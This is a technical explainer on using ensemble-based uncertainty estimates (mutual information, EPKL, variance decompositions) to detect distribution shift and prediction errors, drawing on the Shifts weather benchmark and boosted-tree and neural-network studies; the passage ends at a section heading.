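# Detecting distribution shift with uncertainty estimates: measures, benchmarks and failures

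## Distribution shift and what an uncertainty score can tell

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data and that of the data it is used on. For example, *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) splits about ten million records from the Yandex Weather service by date and climate. Each record pairs 123 meteorological features, most of them outputs of forecasting systems, with the air temperature that a station measured two metres above the ground. The roughly three million training records run from September 2018 to early April 2019 and come only from tropical, dry and mild climates. *Shifts* then applies the trained models to data from snowy and polar climates, recorded between mid-May and early July 2019.

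Evaluation data that match the training data are called in-domain data, and evaluation data that differ from them in a known way are called shifted data. An ensemble is a group of models for the same task whose predictions are averaged and compared. An ensemble of ten models had a root-mean-square error (a typical size of error that gives large misses extra weight) of 1.52 degrees Celsius on new records from the same months and climates as the training data, and 2.37 degrees on the snowy and polar records. A second ensemble, which sorted the weather into nine classes of cloud and precipitation, was correct on 68.2% of the in-domain records and 46.7% of the shifted ones.

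The drop is easy to measure once the stations have reported. But when the forecast is made, a prediction of 14 degrees looks the same whether or not the training data covered such a place. An uncertainty score is a second number that accompanies each prediction and should be high where the prediction deserves less trust. Users want it to warn them both when the input is unlike the training data and when the prediction is probably wrong. A score that does one of these well can still do the other badly.

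### Kinds of shift

A model of this sort learns from pairs, an input x and an outcome y. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and p(y|x) describes how the outcome varies for a given input. Under *covariate shift*, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. Readings from a continental interior in June are presumably rare in the Yandex training records, and that alone can raise the error, because the model fitted the relation between readings and temperature only where it had data. In the weather case, p(y|x) may change too, because climate type is not among the model's inputs and identical readings could go with different temperatures in different climates.

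The same joint distribution can also be written as p(y) p(x|y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses this form to define *label shift*, a change in how often each outcome occurs while the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. For example, rain might become twice as common while rainy hours look the same as before. The overall mix of inputs then changes too, and covariate shift and label shift often follow from each other. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) calls these two shifts arguably the most popular assumptions in the field, partly because they make the mathematics manageable, and reports the criticism that neither alone is enough for common tasks.

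New classes are a more severe change. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane, so every label it can choose is wrong. The weather data nearly had this problem. The training months and climates did not include every precipitation class, so Malinin and colleagues filled the gap with two dummy rows, with each feature set to its training-data average.

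In *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and labels, p(y|x), changes. Suppose every station swapped its thermometer for one that reads two degrees high, while the 123 features stayed as they were. Then p(y|x) would change but p(x) would not. Researchers who study data streams call concept shift real drift and covariate shift virtual drift. These names are unfortunate because covariate shift can also seriously harm a model's performance.

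### A change that leaves the inputs alone

No score computed from inputs alone can detect a pure concept shift, in which p(y|x) changes but p(x) stays the same. Once training ends, the model is a fixed function, and so is its uncertainty score s(x). The distribution of scores over a batch of inputs therefore depends only on p(x), and a pure concept shift leaves it unchanged. An alarm rule that went off for 5% of batches before the shift will still go off for 5% of batches after it. Averaging the scores or applying a more sophisticated statistical test does not help, because these procedures still use only the inputs.

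*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) proves that if images look the same under two possible labelling schemes, no method can determine from the unlabelled images alone which scheme is in use. The proof does not rule out identifying the scheme with side information, such as a notice that someone has revised the labels.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) produced the effect deliberately in *When to Trust a PFN*. They built a shift detector for models that predict from tables of data, then tested it on batches in which they had shuffled the meaning of the class labels but left the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points across ten datasets. On nine of them, the detector's ROC-AUC (explained below; 50% is guessing) stayed within three points of its level with no shift. On the tenth, a dataset of forest cover types, it rose from 57%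 to 79%, and the researchers traced this to their sampling, which had slightly disturbed the inputs.

They also ran the opposite experiment, changing the class frequencies while keeping the relation fixed. Accuracy barely moved, yet the alarm detected the change 92% to 100% of the time on seven of the ten datasets. It missed the change on two others, where the classes have such similar inputs that even a large change in their frequencies hardly alters p(x). On most datasets, then, the alarm detected a change that had little effect on accuracy, although it had hardly responded to the earlier change that ruined it.

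Pooling scores over many inputs has the same limit. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) pooled them over 10,000 images and reached 95.5% at detecting corrupted pictures, but exactly 50% when only the labels changed. Sanderink mainly studies a model that ranks shares, tested on historical data. There, pooled scores separated good trading days from bad ones at about 55%, while an index built from the model's realised success did better, at 72%, because it used outcomes.

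Shuffled labels are an extreme case. In practice, the inputs and their relation to the outcomes often change together, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts this mixture among the changes that one can detect without outcomes. However, one detects only the change in the inputs. Some outcomes are needed to tell how much the relation has changed.

### Data, knowledge and total uncertainty

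When the inputs do change, whether a score responds depends on the kind of uncertainty it measures. *Data uncertainty*, also known as aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise or ambiguity in the outcome itself. Malinin and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches a T-junction without indicating. It may turn left or right, and more recordings of such junctions would not show which way it will turn. *Knowledge uncertainty*, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of relevant training data. It arises, for example, when a motion-prediction model for self-driving cars is used in a city whose roads and driving habits its training data didn't cover.

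*Total uncertainty* is the uncertainty of the final prediction, including both noise and missing knowledge. The silent car at a T-junction in the new city is an example. When uncertainty is measured as variance, the two parts add (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*). If noise contributes a variance of 3 and missing knowledge a variance of 1, the total is 4.

A curve-fitting example shows why knowledge uncertainty can be expected to rise on unfamiliar inputs. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trains a model on points from a sine wave between −π and π. The points determine the curve's shape within that range, but beyond it, curves that rise, fall or flatten out can all fit the training points equally well. A method that accounts for all of these curves should therefore give a wide spread of predictions there. Measurement noise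 need not increase outside the range, so data uncertainty can stay level while knowledge uncertainty grows. This is why knowledge uncertainty looks like the natural quantity for detecting shift.

Textbooks often define knowledge uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that whether more data removes it depends on where the data come from. In Young's construction, every training input is X = 0, and the labels there are fair coin flips. At X = 1, the label equals a hidden bit that was set by a fair coin flip. The uncertainty about that label is one bit, and all of it is knowledge uncertainty, since anyone told the hidden bit would have none. A single example at X = 1 would remove this uncertainty, but a billion more at X = 0 would not reduce it. Similarly, ten more winters of records from mild climates might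 do little to improve a forecast in a snowy one.

A practical score only estimates the ideal quantity discussed so far. Haußmann and colleagues class domain shift as a source of knowledge uncertainty but add that whether the estimate rises depends on the method, because most methods are calibrated only for test data that resemble the training data. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object to the vocabulary. Researchers have used "epistemic" for quantities based on density, information and variance, which need not agree, and the paper lists as misleading the claim that epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data. The objection seems right as a warning about computed scores, but the sine-curve argument is still a reason to try them. Even in Valdenegro-Toro's own notes, a network trained on handwritten digits gave low uncertainty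 to some pictures of clothing and high uncertainty to some ordinary digits.

### Shift detection and error detection

*Shift detection*, also known as out-of-distribution detection, uses a score to decide whether an input comes from shifted data. *Error detection* uses a score to decide whether a prediction is likely to be wrong. The two would coincide if models were right on all familiar inputs and wrong on all shifted ones. For a car's path or a temperature, "right" means close enough to the truth. Band, Malinin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the Shifts Challenge*, describe driving scenes where a model is wrong on familiar inputs and others where it is right on shifted ones. These scenes fill two cells of the table.

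| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | An ordinary Moscow street, for a model trained in Moscow | A Moscow street with extremely dense traffic, rare in the training data |
| **Shifted input** | A street in Tel Aviv that closely resembles those in Moscow | A picture of an airplane, for a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" |

A shift detector has to separate the rows of this table, while an error detector has to separate the columns. A good error detector should score the dense Moscow street high and the familiar-looking Tel Aviv street low, and a good shift detector should do the reverse. Band and colleagues concluded that shift detection is the wrong test of uncertainty on real-world data, and they scored their competition with retention curves, which show how the average error falls as the true values replace the most uncertain predictions.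 Retention curves suit a driver who has to decide when to take the wheel, but shift detection is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to collect data in a new city.

The usual measure of detection is ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random shifted input scores higher than a random in-domain one, with a tie counting as half. For example, suppose three shifted inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four in-domain inputs score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The shifted input at 0.9 scores higher than all four in-domain inputs, the one at 0.6 higher than three, and the one at 0.3 higher than two. The shifted input therefore scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs, which gives a ROC-AUC of 75%. Guessing gives 50%. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the ROC-AUC. For error detection, the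 same count compares wrong predictions with right ones.

ROC-AUC can show how much detecting shift differs from detecting errors in the precipitation results above. For a yes-or-no flag, it is the average of the share of targets flagged and the share of non-targets left unflagged. A perfect shift detector flags every shifted record and no others. The ensemble is wrong on 31.8% of in-domain records and 53.3% of shifted ones, so with equal numbers of each, this detector would flag about 63% of all errors and leave about 59% of all correct predictions unflagged. Its ROC-AUC for detecting errors would be about 61%. A perfect error detector would also score about 61% at detecting shift, because it would flag 53.3% of the shifted records and leave 68.2% of the in-domain ones unflagged.

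ROC-AUC also does not depend on how rare shifted inputs are. Suppose ten inputs in a thousand are shifted, and a detector with a good ROC-AUC, at some threshold, flags nine of them and 10% of the rest. It then raises nine true alarms and 99 false ones.

### Origins in 2016

Much of the problem's present form comes from two 2016 papers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda, has a section on models that are trained on one distribution with plenty of labelled data, then run on another with little or none. Its example is a cleaning robot trained on factory floors that uses the same harsh chemicals in an office, or washes an office pet with soap. The agenda's two aims are for a system to perform well on the new distribution as often as possible, and to give some signal when it performs badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. It also warns that the covariate-shift assumption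 can lead to silent failures because it is untestable without the missing outcomes.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, turned the signalling aim into a benchmark. They treated error detection and shift detection as related problems and tested one simple score on both. A classifier's last step, the softmax, converts its raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one. The score is the largest of these probabilities, and a low value counts as suspicious. For error detection, the score reached a ROC-AUC of 97% on handwritten digits and 87% on a harder set of small photographs with 100 classes. For shift detection, the score from a classifier of ten kinds of object reached 95% at distinguishing its usual photographs from pictures of scenes.

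The same probabilities were badly misleading when taken at face value. The digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The score still separated noise from digits with a ROC-AUC of 90%, because real digits usually received an even higher probability. Detection was weaker when the shift was slight. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the ROC-AUC was 80% on tweets but only 61% on blog posts, which are closer in style to newspapers.

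*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection". In 2025, Li and colleagues found that Hendrycks and Gimpel's score was still highly competitive with its many successors. But Li and colleagues argue that all these scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits an input, not whether the input came from a different distribution.

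## Uncertainty measures computed from an ensemble's predictions

A classifier that gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5 may have received an ambiguous input or one unlike anything in its training data, and its output alone doesn't show which. An ensemble can help separate the two cases. Its members should all put the probability near 0.5 on an ambiguous input of a familiar kind, but they may disagree on an unfamiliar input, as in the sine-wave example, because the training data doesn't determine their predictions there. Some ensemble scores therefore measure how uncertain the averaged prediction is, and others measure how much the members disagree.

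### Networks trained from different seeds

The most direct way to get several predictions is to train the same network several times. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) build a *deep ensemble* by starting each copy from different random weights, shuffling the training examples differently for each, and averaging the outputs. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, and copies that start from different weights usually end at different settings.

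Every ensemble member trains on the whole training set. An older technique called bagging gives each member a random sample of the examples, drawn with replacement, so the members differ more. Such a sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks perform worse. They recommend five members as a default. The members don't interact during training, so five machines can train them at the same time.

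### Dropout left on at prediction time

Dropout is a training technique that reduces overfitting by setting a random selection of a network's units to zero at each step. Engineers normally switch it off when training ends, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on. They run the same input through the network T times, drop a new random set of units each time, and compute the mean and variance of the T outputs. This method, called *Monte Carlo dropout*, works without retraining on any network that already uses dropout.

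Gal and Ghahramani justify the method with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian would use the training data to assign a probability to every possible setting of the weights, then average the predictions over this distribution, called the posterior. Doing this exactly is infeasible for a neural network, but they show that ordinary dropout training approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to functions. On this view, each random set of dropped units is an approximate draw from the posterior.

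Lakshminarayanan and colleagues think it more plausible that dropout trains an ensemble whose members share weights than that it approximates a Bayesian posterior. They point out that a real posterior has to depend on the data, and engineers often fix the dropout rate without tuning it to the data. This is a fair objection to the Bayesian interpretation, but it doesn't show how well the method works in practice.

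Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated the hoped-for behaviour with networks fitted to about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa, Hawaii. They used the networks to predict a value far outside the record. With dropout switched off, the network confidently predicted an absurd level. The prediction was still absurd with dropout left on, but the outputs varied widely from pass to pass.

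The estimated spread is noisier when it comes from fewer passes. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which compares methods for networks that replace engineering simulations, states that under idealised sampling, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from S samples is about 1/√(2(S − 1)). That is 16% for 20 passes and 5% for 200. For five samples it is about 35%, so the spread of a five-member deep ensemble is a rough estimate. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes in its tests of binary classifiers and found that using 50 or 500 made no significant difference.

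### Boosted trees and virtual ensembles

Many tables of data, including the Yandex weather records, suit decision trees better than they suit most neural networks. A decision tree asks a series of questions about an input's features and ends at a leaf that holds a predicted value. *Gradient boosting* adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors that the earlier ones left:

F_t(x) = F_{t−1}(x) + ε h_t(x)

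Here h_t is the tree added at step t, and ε is a small learning rate. A boosted model is a sum of trees, but its trees can't serve as separate ensemble members, because tree 700, for example, predicts only a correction to the first 699.

Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, therefore use whole boosted models as members. In *stochastic gradient boosting*, each new tree learns from a random part of the training rows (half of them, in their experiments), so a different random seed produces a different model. They also tried *stochastic gradient Langevin boosting* (SGLB), which adds random noise to the errors each tree fits and slightly shrinks the running sum at every step. With the noise set correctly and enough steps, SGLB models behave like draws from the true posterior. Plain stochastic boosting has no such guarantee, although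 the two methods performed almost equally well.

They also found a way to get an ensemble from one model. The first 550 trees of an SGLB model form a usable model on their own, as do the first 600. From a model of 1,000 trees, they kept the ten states at 550, 600 and so on up to 1,000, and called this a *virtual ensemble*. They discarded states from the first half of training because the link to the posterior holds only after many steps, and they left gaps of 50 trees to make the states less alike. The states are still strongly correlated because each one contains all the trees of the earlier ones, so they disagree much less than ten independent models would.

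CatBoost, an open-source boosting library, supports virtual ensembles. According to its *Uncertainty* documentation page, a user trains one model with the PosteriorSampling option, and CatBoost then divides that model into a virtual ensemble.

### What the extra predictions cost

The methods differ in where they use computing resources. The table's figures are the settings from *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* for neural networks and from Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko for boosted trees.

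| Method | Models to train | Models to store | Model runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Ten independent boosted models | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Virtual ensemble of ten | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A virtual ensemble needs only one run because its ten predictions are partial sums that a boosted model computes anyway as it adds up its trees. The passes of Monte Carlo dropout can run at the same time, so the user need not wait longer, but each pass adds computation. Training ten boosted models can also be practical. For the weather data in *Shifts*, Malinin and colleagues trained ten for each task, in under eight hours on an ordinary laptop.

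Whether the methods that need more computation are worth using depends on the task. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty estimation, compares methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A deep ensemble clearly beat a single network at detecting shift, but had no clear advantage when the task was to withhold the least certain predictions.

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compares ten separate networks with Monte Carlo dropout on simulated crashes of a car's bumper beam. The ten networks gave more accurate predictions, but their uncertainty ranges were far too narrow. Monte Carlo dropout gave ranges wide enough to contain the true values and needed a tenth as much training. This single small benchmark provides little evidence about shift detection, because the ROC-AUC does not change when all the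 ranges are too narrow by the same factor.

BatchEnsemble is one intermediate design, in which the members share most of their weights. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compares it with deep ensembles and dropout on tabular data with distribution shift. On census records, BatchEnsemble gave the best uncertainty estimates, followed by the deep ensemble and then dropout. However, the shift in those records had little or no effect on the knowledge uncertainty of any of the three methods.

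### Scores for classification

Suppose an ensemble has M members, and member m gives class k the probability p_m(k). The ensemble's prediction is the average:

p̄(k) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(k)

The simplest score is *negative confidence*, the largest averaged probability with its sign reversed so that a higher value means more uncertainty:

−max_k p̄(k)

This is Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax score applied to the average. A common alternative is the *entropy* of the average:

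H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄(k) ln p̄(k)

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and has a maximum of ln K when all K classes are equally likely. Unlike confidence, entropy also depends on the lower probabilities. The predictions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) are equally confident, but their entropies are 0.673 and 0.950. Confidence and entropy both measure total uncertainty, and because they use only the members' average prediction, they don't show whether the members agreed.

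*Mutual information* recovers that information by subtracting the members' own average entropy:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

The subtracted term estimates data uncertainty, which is the uncertainty about the label that would remain if we knew which member was right. The difference estimates knowledge uncertainty. It equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the label, in nats, from learning which member was right.

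The other disagreement scores use the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how badly one distribution, q, stands in for another, p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p(k) ln [p(k)/q(k)]

It is zero when the two are identical, and swapping p and q usually changes its value. Mutual information equals the average of KL(p_m‖p̄), the divergence from each member to the ensemble's average. *Expected pairwise KL divergence*, or EPKL, instead compares the members with each other:

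EPKL = (1/M²) Σ_m Σ_n KL(p_m‖p_n)

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, introduced a further measure, *reverse mutual information* or RMI, which swaps the two distributions inside mutual information:

RMI = (1/M) Σ_m KL(p̄‖p_m)

RMI was designed for outputs such as translated sentences, where it is easier to estimate than mutual information, but it also applies to single labels.

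The three disagreement scores obey a simple identity. Writing out the logarithm in EPKL and averaging over the members gives

EPKL = −Σ_k p̄(k) (1/M) Σ_n ln p_n(k) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

Now subtract H(p̄) from the first term and add it to the second. The first becomes RMI and the second becomes mutual information, so

EPKL = MI + RMI

None of these quantities can be negative, so EPKL is never smaller than mutual information.

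An example with two members and two classes shows what each score responds to. In the first case, both members predict (0.5, 0.5). In the second, one member predicts (0.99, 0.01) and the other predicts (0.01, 0.99). The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases.

| Score | Both members: (0.5, 0.5) | Members: (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative confidence | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.693 | 0.693 |
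| Mutual information | 0 | 0.637 |
| RMI | 0 | 1.614 |
| EPKL | 0 | 2.252 |

In the second case, each member has an entropy of only 0.056, and 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637. Almost all of the total uncertainty is then disagreement. Negative confidence and entropy can't tell the cases apart. (The last two decimals of MI and RMI add up to 2.251 because of rounding.)

The value of EPKL depends on whether the average includes each member paired with itself. The formula above includes these self-pairs, which contribute zero, and averages over all M² ordered pairs. Here the two self-pairs give 0 and the other two pairs give 4.503 each, for an average of 2.252. Leaving out the self-pairs gives 4.503. In general, leaving them out multiplies EPKL by M/(M − 1), and the identity with mutual information and RMI no longer holds. If the number of members is fixed, both conventions rank the inputs in the same order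 and give the same ROC-AUC, but an alarm threshold set under one would be wrong under the other.

The disagreement scores also differ in how they treat very small probabilities. If the opposed members' predictions become more extreme, at (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999), mutual information rises only from 0.637 to 0.685, while EPKL rises by half, to 3.446. Mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of members, here 0.693. EPKL and RMI have no upper limit, because a member that assigns almost no probability to a class adds a very large logarithm when other members assign that class a non-negligible probability.

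The scores can therefore rank inputs differently. Suppose an ensemble's two members predict (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) on one input, and (0.999, 0.001) and (0.7, 0.3) on another. Mutual information is higher for the first input (0.193 versus 0.114), but RMI is higher for the second (0.339 versus 0.223), even though both members favour the same class there.

Researchers disagree about which of these scores best represents knowledge uncertainty. Malinin and Gales prefer mutual information in one respect, because adding it to data uncertainty gives exactly the entropy of the ensemble's prediction, whereas adding EPKL does not. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) argues that this entropy is the wrong total. Mutual information compares each member with the average as if the average were true, but perhaps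 no plausible model makes that prediction. If one member predicts 0.99 and the other 0.01, for instance, the average is 0.5, which neither predicts. When one member is right but nobody knows which, it is more natural to measure how badly each would do if another were true, as EPKL does. Adding EPKL to data uncertainty gives a different total, the average cross-entropy between pairs of members.

This argument assumes that any member of the ensemble could be the true model. In practice, the choice between mutual information and EPKL seems to matter most for ensembles that need little compute. Schweighofer and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on pictures of objects outside the known classes. With Monte Carlo dropout, ROC-AUC was 68.2% for mutual information and 72.0% for EPKL. With an ensemble of separately trained networks, the figures were 71.7% and 71.8%, a difference well within the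 variation between runs. More fundamentally, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, consider the split into data and knowledge uncertainty itself unreliable in practical ensembles.

### Scores for regression

When the outcome is a number, such as a temperature, each member can predict a normal distribution with mean μ_m and variance σ_m². The variance is the member's estimate of the noise, and it can differ from input to input. To train such a member, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues minimise

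½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y is the observed outcome. A larger variance reduces the penalty for a big miss but increases the first term, so the loss is lowest when the variance matches the typical squared miss. They checked whether this was worth the trouble on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³. A common shortcut is to train members that output only a single number and to use the spread of those numbers as the uncertainty. It did worse than members that also learned a variance.

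The ensemble's prediction is an equal mixture of the members' distributions. Its mean is the average μ̄ = (1/M) Σ_m μ_m. To find its variance, note that a distribution with mean μ_m and variance σ_m² has an average squared value of σ_m² + μ_m². Averaging over the members and subtracting the squared mean gives

Total variance = (1/M) Σ_m (σ_m² + μ_m²) − μ̄²

The terms can be regrouped as

Total variance = (1/M) Σ_m (μ_m − μ̄)² + (1/M) Σ_m σ_m²

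The first part is the variance of the means, which estimates knowledge uncertainty. The second is the mean of the variances, which estimates data uncertainty.

For example, let one member predict N(10, 1), a normal distribution with mean 10 and variance 1, and let another predict N(14, 1). Their average is 12, and each mean lies 2 away from it, so the variance of the means is 4. The mean of the variances is 1, and the total is 4 + 1 = 5. Two members that both predicted N(12, 5) would also have a total variance of 5, but all of it would be data uncertainty. (The formula divides by M. The usual correction for small samples divides by M − 1 and would give 8 for the variance of the means.)

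Entropy and mutual information are harder to use here, because the entropy of a mixture of normal distributions has no simple formula. EPKL does, since it compares only two normal distributions at a time:

KL(N(μ_m, σ_m²)‖N(μ_n, σ_n²)) = ln(σ_n/σ_m) + [σ_m² + (μ_m − μ_n)²]/(2σ_n²) − ½

Averaged over all ordered pairs, the logarithms cancel, which leaves

EPKL = (1/(2M²)) Σ_m Σ_n { [σ_m² + (μ_m − μ_n)²]/σ_n² − 1 }

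*Regression Prior Networks* (2020) gives the same pairwise average for a single network that outputs a distribution over normal distributions. If two ensemble members predict N(10, 1) and N(14, 1), the KL divergence is 8 in each direction and 0 between each prediction and itself, so the expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL), averaged over all four pairs, is 4.

This equals the variance of the means only because of the numbers in the example. If all members predict the same variance σ², EPKL is the variance of the means divided by σ². With N(10, 4) and N(14, 4), the variance of the means is still 4 but EPKL falls to 1, because a gap of four degrees is less remarkable when the noise is larger. EPKL also doesn't depend on units, so converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies the variance of the means by 3.24 but doesn't change EPKL. Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko warn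 that the variance scores depend on scale, which can cause problems when predictions on shifted data are much larger or smaller than usual.

EPKL also increases when members predict the same mean but different noise variances. For N(10, 1) and N(10, 4), the variance of the means is zero, while EPKL is 0.281. This can help detect shift if unfamiliar inputs make the noise estimates erratic, but it also makes EPKL sensitive to a member that predicts an unreasonably small variance.

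### What the scores detected in boosted trees

Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko first tested their ensembles on synthetic data, where they knew which inputs were unfamiliar. The data had two features with nine possible values each, giving 81 combinations. They drew 1,000 training examples for every combination outside a heart-shaped region and none for those inside it. Total uncertainty took arbitrary values inside the heart, but knowledge uncertainty, computed from ten SGLB models, perfectly separated the combinations inside the heart from those outside.

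A three-class spiral with continuous features was harder. Trees give an input outside the training range the same prediction as the nearest training examples. The ensemble members also placed the borders between classes at slightly different points, so some knowledge uncertainty appeared along these borders even though the inputs there were familiar. In both experiments, knowledge uncertainty was much smaller than data uncertainty. The researchers therefore expected it to help detect unfamiliar inputs but add little to a single model's ability to detect errors.

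They then used 18 real datasets, eight for classification and ten for regression, with between 308 and about 515,000 examples. Each full ensemble had ten models of 1,000 trees each. They used the ordinary test rows as in-domain data and took an equal number of shifted rows from an unrelated dataset, usually one of audio features of songs. They normalised the numeric values in the shifted rows with the training data's means and variances, and filled in categories at random.

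They measured total uncertainty by entropy or total variance, and knowledge uncertainty by mutual information or the variance of the means. They scored shift detection by ROC-AUC and error detection by the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 100 for a perfect ranking of errors and 0 for a random one. The table shows their SGLB results averaged over the datasets.

| Task | Single model | Ten models, total uncertainty | Ten models, knowledge uncertainty | Virtual ensemble, knowledge uncertainty |
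|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection, classification | 60 | 60 | 47 | 31 |
| Error detection, regression | 54 | 55 | 34 | 35 |
| Shift detection, classification | 58 | 64 | 91 | 84 |
| Shift detection, regression | 66 | 70 | 78 | 56 |

For error detection, total uncertainty was clearly better than knowledge uncertainty, but ten models were barely better than one. Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko explain that the knowledge component is too small to change the total much, and that a boosted model is already a sum of many trees, so averaging ten of them produces a larger sum. The predictions hardly improved either; on census data, for example, the error rate fell from 12.7% to 12.6%.

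Using an ensemble instead of a single model improved shift detection, though not in every case. On a dataset of used cars, a single model's uncertainty had a ROC-AUC of 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the model tended to be more confident about rows of song data than about real cars. The mutual information of ten models reached 98%. On Amazon's data, SGLB's knowledge uncertainty did worse than its total uncertainty, at 74% against 86%, although with plain stochastic boosting it did slightly better, at 88% against 86%. On one regression dataset, no score reached 50%.

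In classification, the virtual ensemble detected shift far better than a single model's ordinary score, without extra computation, but in regression it did worse. The researchers suggest that the categorical features in their classification datasets made the partial models more diverse. Random forests avoid the problem of too little diversity because their trees learn independently. When the researchers split one forest into ten groups of 100 trees, its average ROC-AUC on the classification datasets was 84%, the same as for ten separate forests.

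Putting song features in the columns of a census table is a much cruder shift than moving to a new climate, so these percentages probably overstate how well the method works, though the weather data showed the same division between the two tasks. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025), a later test on classes with a natural order, such as ratings, found the advantage of knowledge uncertainty less dependable for trees. With ensembles of small neural networks, knowledge uncertainty was the best shift detector on every dataset. With boosted trees from another library, LightGBM, it sometimes lost to another kind of uncertainty. The researchers think this is likely because networks extend their decision rules into unfamiliar regions and become confident there, so only their disagreement reveals the shift. Trees send unfamiliar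 inputs to leaves that already contain a mixture of classes, which raises data uncertainty as well.

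## Limits of ensemble disagreement as a sign of shift

The members of an ensemble can agree on an unfamiliar input and all be wrong. Suppose five networks trained to tell cats from dogs each give a picture of an airplane a 99% probability of being a dog. The average prediction is then 99%, its entropy is only 0.056, and mutual information, RMI and EPKL are all zero. An ordinary picture of a dog could produce the same numbers. Similarly, if five members all forecast 14 degrees for a place where the temperature is −5, the variance of the means is zero.

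The members of a deep ensemble share their architecture and training data, so they may well extrapolate in the same direction and agree on shifted inputs. As Aldomà and colleagues put it, disagreement measures the conflict among the hypotheses in the ensemble, but not ignorance about hypotheses missing from it.

### The ceiling on mutual information

Mutual information has a further limit, which applies even when the members disagree completely. Suppose someone picks one of M members at random, draws a label y from its prediction, and reveals only the label. Mutual information is symmetric, so the amount that the member m reveals about the label equals the amount that the label reveals about the member:

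MI = H(m) − H(m|y) ≤ H(m) = ln M

H(m) is the uncertainty about which member was picked, which is ln M because all M members are equally likely. H(m|y) is the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. Since it can't be negative, H(m) − H(m|y) is at most ln M, or about 1.61 nats for five members. An ensemble reaches this maximum only if no two members give any probability to the same class, so that the label always identifies the member.

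The number of classes K sets a second limit, ln K, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction. With ten classes, going from five members to ten raises the overall limit from 1.61 to 2.30, and adding more members doesn't raise it further.

Aldomà and colleagues derive a related bound on total uncertainty. The average probability of a label is at most the highest probability that any member gives it, and at least 1/M of that. The entropy of the average therefore lies in an interval of width ln M, whose position depends only on the highest probabilities. They conclude that different degrees of shift can produce similar scores, because once disagreement reaches its maximum, a stranger input can't increase it. EPKL and the variance of the means have no maximum, but they are zero when all the members make the same mistake.

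In practice, ensemble disagreement may seldom come near its maximum. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, trained five networks to recognise facial expressions and then gave them 176 pictures that contained no face. The mean mutual information was 0.104 on ordinary faces and 0.232 on the faceless pictures, about a seventh of the maximum. The main problem was that the networks still largely agreed on the faceless pictures.

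### A test with photographs and house numbers

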